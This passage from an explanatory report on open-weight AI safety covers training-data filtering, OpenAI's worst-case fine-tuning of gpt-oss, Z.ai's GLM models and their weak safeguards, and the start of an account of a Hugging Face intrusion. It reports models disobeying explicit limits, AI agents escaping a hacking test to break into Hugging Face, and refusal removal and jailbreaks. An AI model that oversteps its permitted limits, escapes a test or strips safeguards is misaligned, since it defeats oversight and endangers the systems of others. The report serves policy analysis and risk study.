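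In Anthropic's July statement on open-weight models, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this work potentially promising for making them safer. Anthropic helped carry out the research. It also sells access to closed models, and could use the same technique to offer customers different versions of them.

GRAM has to be part of the original training, but *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to adapt a finished "mixture-of-experts" model, which passes each word to a few of its many specialised blocks. The method adds new blocks, moves the hazardous knowledge into them and deletes them before release. Some of that knowledge stays in the rest of the model and is an obvious target for an attacker, because the method suppresses it with the same kind of unlearning that Rathi and Radford found easier to reverse than filtering.

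### Which dangers a filter can reach

All of these methods depend on identifying which text teaches the dangerous ability. This is plausible for some pathogen work, because knowledge of how a particular virus mutates, or how to produce it in a laboratory, is precise and comes from a small number of documents. A model trained without those documents can still learn how cells divide. The boundary is blurred, since vaccine makers need some of the same knowledge as weapon makers, but most users of a general-purpose model would never notice the omission.

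Filtering training data affects bad behaviour differently from dangerous knowledge. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs no special facts to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request, because it can do both with words it has learned from ordinary text. The same is true of writing a phishing email, which requires only knowing how people write to one another at work.

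Hacking is the hardest case because, although it requires expertise, a good programmer already has much of it. To find a flaw in software, a model has to read the code closely, work out what it does and notice where that differs from what its author intended. A programmer fixing a bug does the same. Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Its hacking skill came from training in coding, reasoning and working independently.

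Roland and colleagues' cybersecurity module held research papers on security, cryptography, networks and operating systems, while the 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code went into the core. Deleting the module might remove some specialist knowledge, but the model would still know how to program. A developer could remove the code as well, but few people would want the resulting model. The researchers accept that it may be impossible to separate a dangerous ability cleanly from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

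Filtering is most useful against biological weapons and least useful against hacking, where open models have recently advanced quickly. Even in biology, it helps only while no unfiltered model of similar ability can be downloaded.

### A slightly less general model

Howard concluded that a developer who wants to ensure safety has to deny users direct access to the model. Filtering the training data partly avoids this need. Anyone can download a filtered model, run it privately and modify it, and it will still help a would-be bioterrorist less than an unfiltered one. The developer lowers one risk by making the model slightly less general, without monitoring or restricting users.

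His premise that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model's safety holds. Nobody can promise that a filtered model will stay ignorant of what was left out, because it can still read what a user gives it and learn from new data, and those abilities are what make it general-purpose.

Because retraining is easy, honest users also lose less. A virology laboratory has the papers, the staff and a legitimate reason to teach the model its subject, and may need only a few hours of computing to do it. An amateur with bad intentions would find this harder. A filter on pathogen knowledge could therefore do well by the net-effect test, because it hinders the people it is aimed at more than the specialists who need the knowledge.

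Howard's worry about power applies more to modular training than to plain filtering. If a developer trains a single model on filtered data, its own staff have the same ignorant model as everyone else. With GRAM, the developer keeps the complete version and decides who else may use it. This is a small advantage if the only module is virology, but four modules give 16 versions of a model, and a developer could just as easily use the method to withhold the subjects customers would pay most for as to withhold dangerous ones.

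## gpt-oss: testing the worst version of a model before release

A developer who expects people to strip a model's refusals can first find out how much harm the model could do without them, and release the model only if that seems acceptable. OpenAI took this approach with gpt-oss. Before releasing it on 5 August 2025, OpenAI's researchers retrained the larger of the two models, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They concluded that even this version was on average less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, and not far ahead of open models already available.

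According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe*, OpenAI delayed the release in July for extra safety testing, and hundreds of copies with the refusals removed have appeared since the model came out. OpenAI had assumed that people would make such copies, so they don't undermine its decision to release the model.

### An absolute test and a relative one

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in hacking or in biology and chemistry. Under OpenAI's risk framework, a model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating a known biological threat. Reaching that level was no longer a remote possibility, because OpenAI had started treating its ChatGPT Agent product as High in biology only weeks earlier.

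OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. A model could pass one of these tests and fail the other, since it might be well below High but far better than any other open model, or dangerous but no more so than a model already on Hugging Face.

### Building the worst version

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical skill, suitable data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They retrained gpt-oss using OpenAI's own tools for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that score well.

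The team rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero and left its general ability intact. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and to answer questions from public and private collections, including the WMDP questions that other researchers had used to test TAR and data filtering. In early trials, the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the team had o3 insert errors into published procedures and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

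For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must break into a program or decode a file to find hidden text. The model had standard security tools and a web browser, but they blocked sites that contained the answers.

### What the retrained model could do

The biology results varied a lot between tests. The open models in this comparison are DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, all Chinese.

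| Biology test | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss against experts | Retrained gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Better | About the same |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | 80% for the experts' most common answers | Worse | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in published procedures | 54% for a strong expert, 42% for the median | Worse than both | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
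| TroubleshootingBench: finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong expert | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

On the long-answer test, the model scored about 0% as released, because it refused to answer. After retraining, it beat the experts.

Wallace and colleagues found that the retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on laboratory know-how and lower on the other three tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests. On average, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek.

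On its second question, OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance open models in biology. That holds for most of the tests but not for TroubleshootingBench, where even the original gpt-oss clearly beat the other open models. Scientists wrote that test from procedures they had used themselves and that aren't available online, so it may be the closest of the four to the help a novice would need. However, the comparison was tilted toward finding an advance, because gpt-oss had extra training and a web browser, while the other open models had neither on these four tests.

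Retraining made little difference to gpt-oss's hacking ability. The retrained model scored 3 percentage points below o3 on professional-level challenges, and its improvement over the original was within the margin of error. Neither it nor o3 could complete any of five simulated network attacks without help. Retraining had no refusals to remove, because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. It mostly failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising ideas too soon.

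OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount it used from several other biology collections. But gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data OpenAI had not cut in the same way. Halving a collection is much milder than the near-total removal in *Deep Ignorance*, so the two results don't conflict. Casper and colleagues suggest that the effect of filtering may depend on how a developer does it.

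### The outside review

OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models) and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its methods. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent.

METR (2025) wrote 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI had asked for suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days. It did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI approve its account before publication. METR removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change.

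METR's main remaining concern was the threshold for calling a model High. It had asked OpenAI for clear criteria, and OpenAI replied that it weighs test results, threats and safeguards together. OpenAI later said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them with METR.

This matters because o3 had already beaten experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. One reviewer recommended leaving ProtocolQA out of the threshold because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that no other test gave the same information, which may well be right. But outsiders cannot tell whether a model has to beat experts on every test to count as High. If it does, one difficult test can keep a fairly dangerous model below the threshold.

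### Marginal risk

OpenAI's comparison with existing open models is an estimate of what gpt-oss added to existing dangers, or its marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for assessing it:

1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate how much of this harm would happen without open models.
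3. Work out how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against whatever is added.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

In biology, for example, someone following these steps would ask what a novice could already learn from textbooks, search engines and closed models, and whether a company that sells DNA would notice a suspicious order. A model that explains a published procedure adds little risk if the procedure is easy to find, or if the novice would fail at a later stage anyway.

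OpenAI's decision followed much of this logic. Wallace and colleagues named the threats, measured what existing models could do, compared gpt-oss with them and described the weaknesses of their tests. They did much less on defences, calling for investment in protection against biological and cyber threats but not estimating how well current protection would work against gpt-oss.

They also measured what the model added only by test scores, while acknowledging that other things could matter, such as how easy a model is to run. This omission could be significant. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion weights and Kimi K2 about a trillion, so running either takes a lot of expensive hardware, while the larger gpt-oss model fits on a single specialised chip. If two models score equally well on questions about pathogens but only one runs on hardware that a small group can afford, publishing that one adds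 risk that test scores don't measure.

### Whether someone else could make it worse

A company's own team may not find the most dangerous version of its model, especially when the company already plans to publish it. Wallace and colleagues say that their hacking data included no previously unknown flaws in real software, that they gave the model fairly basic tools, and that they did not put the filtered biology documents back into its training. METR points out that they also left out some richer organisations, such as a biology start-up that might retrain the model heavily for honest reasons and then publish the result.

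OpenAI can answer that few attackers have comparable training tools or expert data. It also tried other ways to make the model better at hacking, and none added more than four percentage points. This makes it unlikely that an ordinary criminal group would have done much better in 2025. It is weaker evidence about what a government could have done, or what people could do with the same weights later.

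Better software built later around the model might fix some of its failures at hacking by keeping track of time, remembering a plan and passing parts of a job to other models. An attacker can also try more often. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts would probably alert the owner of a live network, but a well-funded attacker could make them unnoticed while searching a private copy of some software for flaws.

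*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* raises the related objection that a safety test applies to one set of weights, while people use thousands of modified versions. Worst-case testing partly answers this because the developer also builds and tests a deliberately harmful version. But the developer can build only a few such versions, using the methods known at the time.

An underestimate of what gpt-oss could do matters less each year, but only because more dangerous open models have replaced it. An attacker in late 2026 has little reason to spend months improving gpt-oss when much stronger open models are free to download.

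### Many small increases

If every developer compares its model with the latest open release, each can correctly report a small increase while the total keeps growing. Suppose that the risk starts at R₀ and that a rule allows each release to add up to δ. After N releases, the risk can be as high as

R₀ + N × δ.

In an invented example, models start at level 70, each release adds 4, and models give novices serious help at level 100. The eighth release takes the level to 102, although it adds no more than any earlier release. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds.

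The baseline for comparison can change quickly, as the gpt-oss review shows. OpenAI first compared its model mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the review, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. Their results helped convince the company that gpt-oss would not significantly advance open models. Other companies' releases therefore made gpt-oss easier to justify. Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open model besides gpt-oss whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning.

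Defenders of judging models by their marginal risk rightly point out that withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one is already available. This is true for each developer separately, but the problem is hard to solve because several releases that each make little difference can together make a large one.

A fixed limit would solve this in principle. OpenAI applied one by requiring that the retrained model stay below High, though nobody outside the company can check that the limit stays fixed. Another solution is to fix the baseline. The second and third steps of Kapoor and colleagues' framework cover harm and defences without open models, so a series of open releases should not make the next one look safer. Developers depart from the framework when they compare a model only with the previous open release.

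More capable models also do not necessarily increase risk, since defences can improve in the meantime. For example, the same biological knowledge would be less dangerous if DNA suppliers screened every order. But a developer who relies on this argument should have evidence that defences have improved.

As open models get better, it becomes easier to argue that a new one adds little to what is already available, but the new model is also more likely to exceed a fixed capability limit. By 2026 OpenAI was treating its GPT-5.6 models as High in both biology and hacking. Under the rule it used for gpt-oss, it could not publish the weights of a model with those abilities, even if many similar models were already available.

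### How far the practice has spread

Most developers of open models have not published tests like OpenAI's. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four kinds of evaluation suited to open release and reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four standards, and most met none, though developers may have run tests they did not publish. Casper co-wrote both this review and the one that singled out gpt-oss, so the two are not fully independent.

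At least one other company has since run similar tests. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported in July that the American company Thinking Machines had published the weights of a model called Inkling. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company says it trained versions of Inkling and a smaller model to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It found no danger beyond that of existing open models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release.

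This was a weaker test than OpenAI's, at least as published. Thinking Machines describes removing the refusals but not training the models to be better at biology or hacking, and it gives no scores. It also earns money from a service for customising models, so it benefits when people consider open models safe enough to use. But it went further than OpenAI by considering whether Inkling would make existing abilities easier to use, for example by handling images and sound.

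Cost may discourage smaller developers from running this kind of test. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours, or about $4 million at an assumed $2 an hour. A test that spent as much as OpenAI's imagined attacker would add at least a quarter to that cost. Removing the refusals is much cheaper, so developers have little excuse for skipping that part of the test.

### What the November 2026 framework asks for

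In a framework published in November 2026, Tse and colleagues call worst-case tests under hostile fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". They also ask developers to consider other ways of altering a model, such as merging it with another or editing its weights directly, and to give auditors full access to the weights. They say developers should repeat the relevant tests whenever they make a major change to a model's training data, training methods or tools.

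Tse and colleagues recommend stricter limits for open models than for closed ones of the same ability, because a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a published model. They sort models into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even after hostile modification, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or widen it in stages, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release. OpenAI's finding about the retrained gpt-oss is roughly the kind of evidence a developer would need to place a model in the green zone.

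The framework is voluntary, unlike the testing requirements that some lawmakers have proposed. Developers largely decide for themselves which zone a model belongs in, and they should consider its abilities, who might misuse it, where people will use it and how well society could cope. Developers that want to publish their models, including Z.ai, which helped write the framework, have an incentive to judge them generously.

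Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases can add up, and tell developers to review the overall trend from time to time. But they recommend lighter checks for models well below the best closed ones. As closed models improve, a model could be well below them and still be more dangerous than anything available in 2025, so a developer who follows this advice would also need to check the model against the fixed red lines.

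## GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3: open release of strong hacking ability

Z.ai, the Chinese company that helped write the November framework, had tried a staged release in August 2026. It announced an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, held back the weights for about two weeks because the model was so good at hacking, and then let anyone download them. A month later Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 built working browser exploits (programs that use a software flaw to break into or take over a system) almost as often as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders in April because of that ability.

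Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019 under the name Zhipu AI. The company publishes model weights and also sells subscriptions and access to its models. Its shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026.

### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, a day after the US government restricted access to two Anthropic models (DeepLearning.AI, *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, downloaded the weights and tested the model on its own servers.

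CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers two hacking tests. In ExploitBench, a model gets 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web programs, along with the fix for each, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. The score is the share of 16 milestones the model reaches, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. The other test is a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges.

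| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| Capture the flag | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. Tests by Britain's AISI had similar results.

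CAISI tested the closed models with their outer filters switched off to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers can use those models only with the filters on. An attacker could use GLM-5.2's full ability but only what a closed service's filters allow, so the scores probably understate how useful GLM-5.2 was to criminals compared with the closed models.

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 with 30 requests that clearly stated a malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them. Publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But on ten ExploitBench tasks with no stated malicious purpose, it never refused to build an exploit, even though each task could run to 300 messages. The refusals seem to depend on users admitting bad intentions, so they will stop only criminals careless enough to do so.

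In biology, GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive questions than the American models but fewer than other Chinese ones. CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easy misuse is, since it tried only prompts and did not change the weights to remove refusals. CAISI works for a government that competes with China over AI, but it also reported results in the model's favour. For instance, none of the publicly available attacks it tried could hijack GLM-5.2 when it was working as an agent.

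Hackers took an interest within days. Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint told Axios, for *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, that people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around the model's refusals. He also said that many of the AI-written exploits and malware researchers had found in real use were not very good, and that most criminals still lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale.

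### Why Z.ai waited two weeks

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Z.ai had started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved it only through post-training, the training that follows pre-training. In the model card, Z.ai writes that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up this training.

They had expected some of it. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the surprise to how much better the model also became at turning flaws into exploits. Z.ai published these results:

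| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding and confirming known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in two hours (of 869) | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in six hours (of 869) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, attribute the Anthropic scores to Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without its hacking safeguards. Whichever model the scores belong to, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than the best closed models at finding flaws and much lower at exploiting flaws. Its exploit scores were also more than double those of its predecessor from two months earlier.

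Z.ai said it needed about two weeks to finish its security assessments and strengthen its safeguards. In the meantime, only selected partners could use the model. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason to delay an open release before. The delay did set a precedent, though Wagner is not a completely detached observer, since Concordia later produced the November framework with Z.ai.

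The delay gave defenders little time. Z.ai's new disclosure site listed more than 2,400 flaws that its GLM models had found, including some in the Linux kernel, which runs much of the internet. Over 1,000 of the flaws were critical or high in severity. A browser maker that ships updates every week can fix a flaw in two weeks, but many hospitals and small firms cannot. By comparison, Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview since April.

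Z.ai was also less cautious with a smaller related model, GLM-5.3 Flash. DeepLearning.AI reported that the company had released the weights of this 320-billion-parameter model, while those of the 753-billion-parameter model were still to come.

### Which safeguards survive a download

Z.ai said it screens risky requests, monitors the model's work, and has trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It also said it reserved the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users through a trusted-access programme.

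Of these protections, only the refusal training comes with the weights, and people can remove it cheaply, as they have from other open models. Z.ai acknowledged on X that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

GLM-5.3's refusal training did little in one independent test, even though nobody had tried to remove it. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular, an AI security company, ran the officially released weights through 13 simulated attacks and the model refused none of them.

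The hosted safeguards also did not stop researchers who used the model much as an attacker would. Staff at Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on access to GLM-5.3 while developing attacks on the Firefox browser, without triggering a safeguard or refusal from any provider, including Z.ai (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*).

A model with 753 billion weights needs a lot of expensive hardware, so many people will pay a hosting company instead of running it themselves. Those companies could watch for attacks, and better monitoring might catch some misuse of open models, though a well-funded group could still buy or rent its own chips. The model's Hugging Face page has shown 410,074 downloads in a month, but that figure does not measure how many people run the model or where they run it.

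### How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview

In its study, published on 29 September, Anthropic measured how often each model could produce a working browser exploit. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The same figures appear in Blanco (2026), *GLM-5.3*. Both models failed most of the time, but an attacker with a private copy can keep trying and needs only one success.

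The result roughly agrees with what others had measured. Z.ai scored GLM-5.3 at 54.4% on ExploitBench, and CAISI had scored Mythos Preview at 57.2%. Z.ai's figures for GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8, which both organisations list, are two or three percentage points higher than CAISI's. If GLM-5.3's score were lowered by that much, it would still not be far behind Mythos Preview's.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers and governments come to see open models as dangerous. Z.ai's own figures can't be relied on to correct for this, because Z.ai also benefits from a high score, which makes its model look advanced. Since both companies have an incentive to overstate the model's ability, tests by outsiders matter more here than usual.

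Those tests support a large improvement. CAISI assessed the model on 17 September and, as Anthropic's researchers note, also ranked it first among open-weight models for hacking. On 30 October Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that the model's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Irregular tested longer attacks, using 13 scenarios that draw on real incidents. A model has to choose a route through a simulated network, carry out steps that depend on one another, and recover when something fails. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Closed models had begun to make similar progress in December 2025, with GPT-5.2. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers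 say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 was still behind the leading models in Irregular's tests.

Irregular also found that memorization may inflate some scores for finding flaws. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had reconstructed some of the original code from memory, which can reveal the planted flaw. The recalled code sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes only supported what it had already worked out. Closed models also recall code this way. CyberGym uses known flaws, so GLM-5.3's narrow lead on that test is weak evidence that it is the best at finding new ones.

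The model repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when Irregular explicitly forbade it. This is also a problem for defenders, because a security team that gives GLM-5.3 access to its own network needs to know that the model will stay within the limits the team sets.

### How often the safeguards failed

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, also report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards in place. The researchers conclude that the weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do.

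Anthropic chose the techniques and tested its own products against them, so the comparison with Claude deserves some caution. Claude's safeguards are not perfect either, since a jailbreak of Fable 5 had caused serious trouble that summer. But CAISI found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2, and neither Irregular nor Epoch AI met any resistance from GLM-5.3. In *a year to fix security*, the software engineer jyn notes that Anthropic has a financial reason to discourage the use of open models, but still thinks the company is right in this case.

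The 64% figure also matters less than it seems, because stronger refusals would have helped mainly on hosted copies, since anyone with the weights could still have trained the refusals away.

### Six Firefox releases

Epoch AI's experiment shows more concretely what an attacker might gain. Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users. Ament and colleagues tested whether GLM-5.3 could use that code to identify the flaw in time to exploit it.

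It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A web page built by the model could steal files from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported that flaw to Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which fixed it in the 27 October release.

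The $1,000 does not cover everything Ament and colleagues spent, which was more than $100,000 in total, including the cost of building a realistic test environment. They meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker, but few unsophisticated hackers could have prepared the experiment. A criminal group, however, could pay for this work once and reuse it. The researchers spent about as much on Chrome and never broke into it. They do not claim to know whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall. They recommend shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, which would help against any model.

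### Five months from vetted partners to everyone

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and limited it to defenders through Project Glasswing. By the end of August, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which was nearly as good at building exploits. In the meantime, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. No company could ban dangerous users from the downloaded model, and it seldom refused requests.

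People worried about open release had warned of this outcome. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote on 17 August that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI, like Anthropic, sells access to closed models.

The security researcher Joshua Saxe had made a related argument about the weaker model in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He writes that no single task holds back most organised cybercrime, but that a privately run agent could still change a great deal if it helped with every stage, from breaking into a network to moving through it. On that view, counting browser exploits misses much of the danger, because most criminals already have ways in and would benefit more from an agent that can do their routine work cheaply and around the clock.

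In June, Tom Uren wrote in Lawfare that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should put more effort into securing their own and private companies' systems. The GLM releases support his first claim, at least over periods longer than several months. But a delay still gives defenders time to secure their systems, and Glasswing shows that some of them will use it.

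### Tools for small security teams

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to how Anthropic had handled Mythos. It argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model providers should not control who gets them. According to Axios, the company wrote on X that a world with open attack surfaces also needs "an open shield". It promised to audit selected open-source projects, give defenders access to its models and add code-checking functions to its commercial programming product.

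This argument deserves to be taken seriously. Two volunteers who maintain widely used software may never be invited to a programme like Glasswing, while attackers can study their code as easily as anyone's. The security company Graphistry said GLM-5.2 was the first open model it would recommend for security work at close to the standard of the best closed models. Hugging Face used the same model to investigate a breach when closed models would not help. Fasano and colleagues agree that GLM-5.3 can help defenders secure their systems.

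But Z.ai could have done much of this without publishing the weights. Its audits and its access programme for defenders would work just as well with a closed model. Publishing the weights also helps people whom no company would vet, who cannot send their code to an outside service, or who do not want to depend on a provider that might change its rules. These needs are real but narrower than the general need for defensive AI.

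Small teams may also gain less from the model than attackers do. A defender has to find a flaw, write a fix that breaks nothing else and persuade users to install it, while an attacker needs only one flaw that somebody has not fixed. Under the net-effect test, publication clearly increases both the harm attackers do and the protection defenders can provide, but nobody has measured either increase. The safeguards on GLM-5.3 hardly affect the balance, because they seem to have stopped neither attackers nor defenders.

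### Nathan Lambert's argument from the lack of attacks

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, argued on 6 October that events were proving the pessimists wrong. He said GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made Mythos Preview seem so dangerous, and its weights had been public for over a month, but there was "little public evidence that much has changed". He thought the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. He expected more security incidents, but as existing trends sped up rather than through a sudden jump in risk.

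He meant that people who fear open models had made a prediction that could turn out false. He later gave examples. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Anthropic had written that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

A rush of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which some people called "Black October". Thieves then stole a very large amount from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but admitted that he was nervous about it and was no expert on security. He regretted the word "fine" because he now expected an expensive and turbulent period in which companies would have to change how they maintain software. He also pointed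 out that a Firefox exploit is only one step in an attack, since a criminal still has to get people to visit the page and then use what they steal.

Lambert deserves credit for stating a view that evidence could overturn and for revisiting it within a month. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* offers a weaker argument against alarm. In July, American and British government testers found that Kimi K3, another Chinese open model, could not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. But Kimi K3 scored only about 32% on ExploitBench in both CAISI's and Z.ai's results, so its failures are weak evidence about what a model that scored 54% can do.

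### What untraced attacks can show

Public reports link few attacks to open models, and even fewer identify the model. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, but Axios' account does not identify the model. Blanco, citing Lambert, wrote that as of 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. At the end of November, *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) listed several serious new flaws and recent breaches, including the theft of $6.34 billion from Binance. It names the victims and the affected software but does not link any of the breaches to a particular model.

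The lack of traced attacks is evidence against the most alarming predictions. If criminals had used GLM-5.3 to shut down banks or power grids across several countries in September, everyone would have known about the damage, even if nobody knew which model they had used. Five weeks without such an event should make people somewhat less worried about an immediate catastrophe.

It is much weaker evidence about ordinary crime. Investigators usually see the results of an attack, and code written by GLM-5.3 is not marked as such. Victims may take months to discover a break-in and may never publish the details. Criminals also need time to build a new tool into their work, so the first weeks after a release may not be typical.

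Some simple arithmetic shows how much attacks can hide. Suppose that criminals carry out n serious attacks with a model, and that each has an independent chance p of being publicly traced to it. The chance that nobody traces any of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 2%, an invented figure, there is about a 36% chance that none of 50 attacks would be traced, and about a 5% chance that none of 150 would be. When p is small and nobody has traced a case, one can rule out with reasonable confidence only totals above about 3/p attacks. If investigators could trace 30% of attacks, the lack of traced cases would rule out more than about ten attacks.

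Attacks are much more likely to be traced when the attacker uses a closed model, because the provider can see the requests. Anthropic, for example, documented what it called the first espionage campaign run largely by AI, in which the attackers used its model Claude. Nobody can write such an account of a model running on a criminal's own machines. A count of publicly traced attacks could therefore make closed models look more dangerous than open ones even if criminals were using open ones more.

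Overall crime figures do not depend on identifying the model behind an attack, but GLM-5.3's effect on them is hard to separate from that of everything else that changed that autumn. Other capable models came out, and defenders were also using AI to search for flaws. Many of Black October's disclosures may have come from defenders finding flaws before criminals did. To learn more, investigators would need to recover attackers' machines or logs, or hosting companies would have to report what they see.

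## The Hugging Face intrusion: safeguards that stopped the defenders

An AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The company had a log of what the attacker had done, which investigators of AI attacks often lack. Its staff first asked closed models to analyse the log, but the models refused, so the staff ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Five days after Hugging Face published this account, OpenAI disclosed that the attacker had been its own models, which had escaped from a hacking test it was running with reduced safeguards.

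The Hugging Face intrusion is probably the clearest public example of a safeguard hindering defenders. People have also drawn much broader conclusions from it, but it is weak evidence for some of them.

### The intrusion and the investigation

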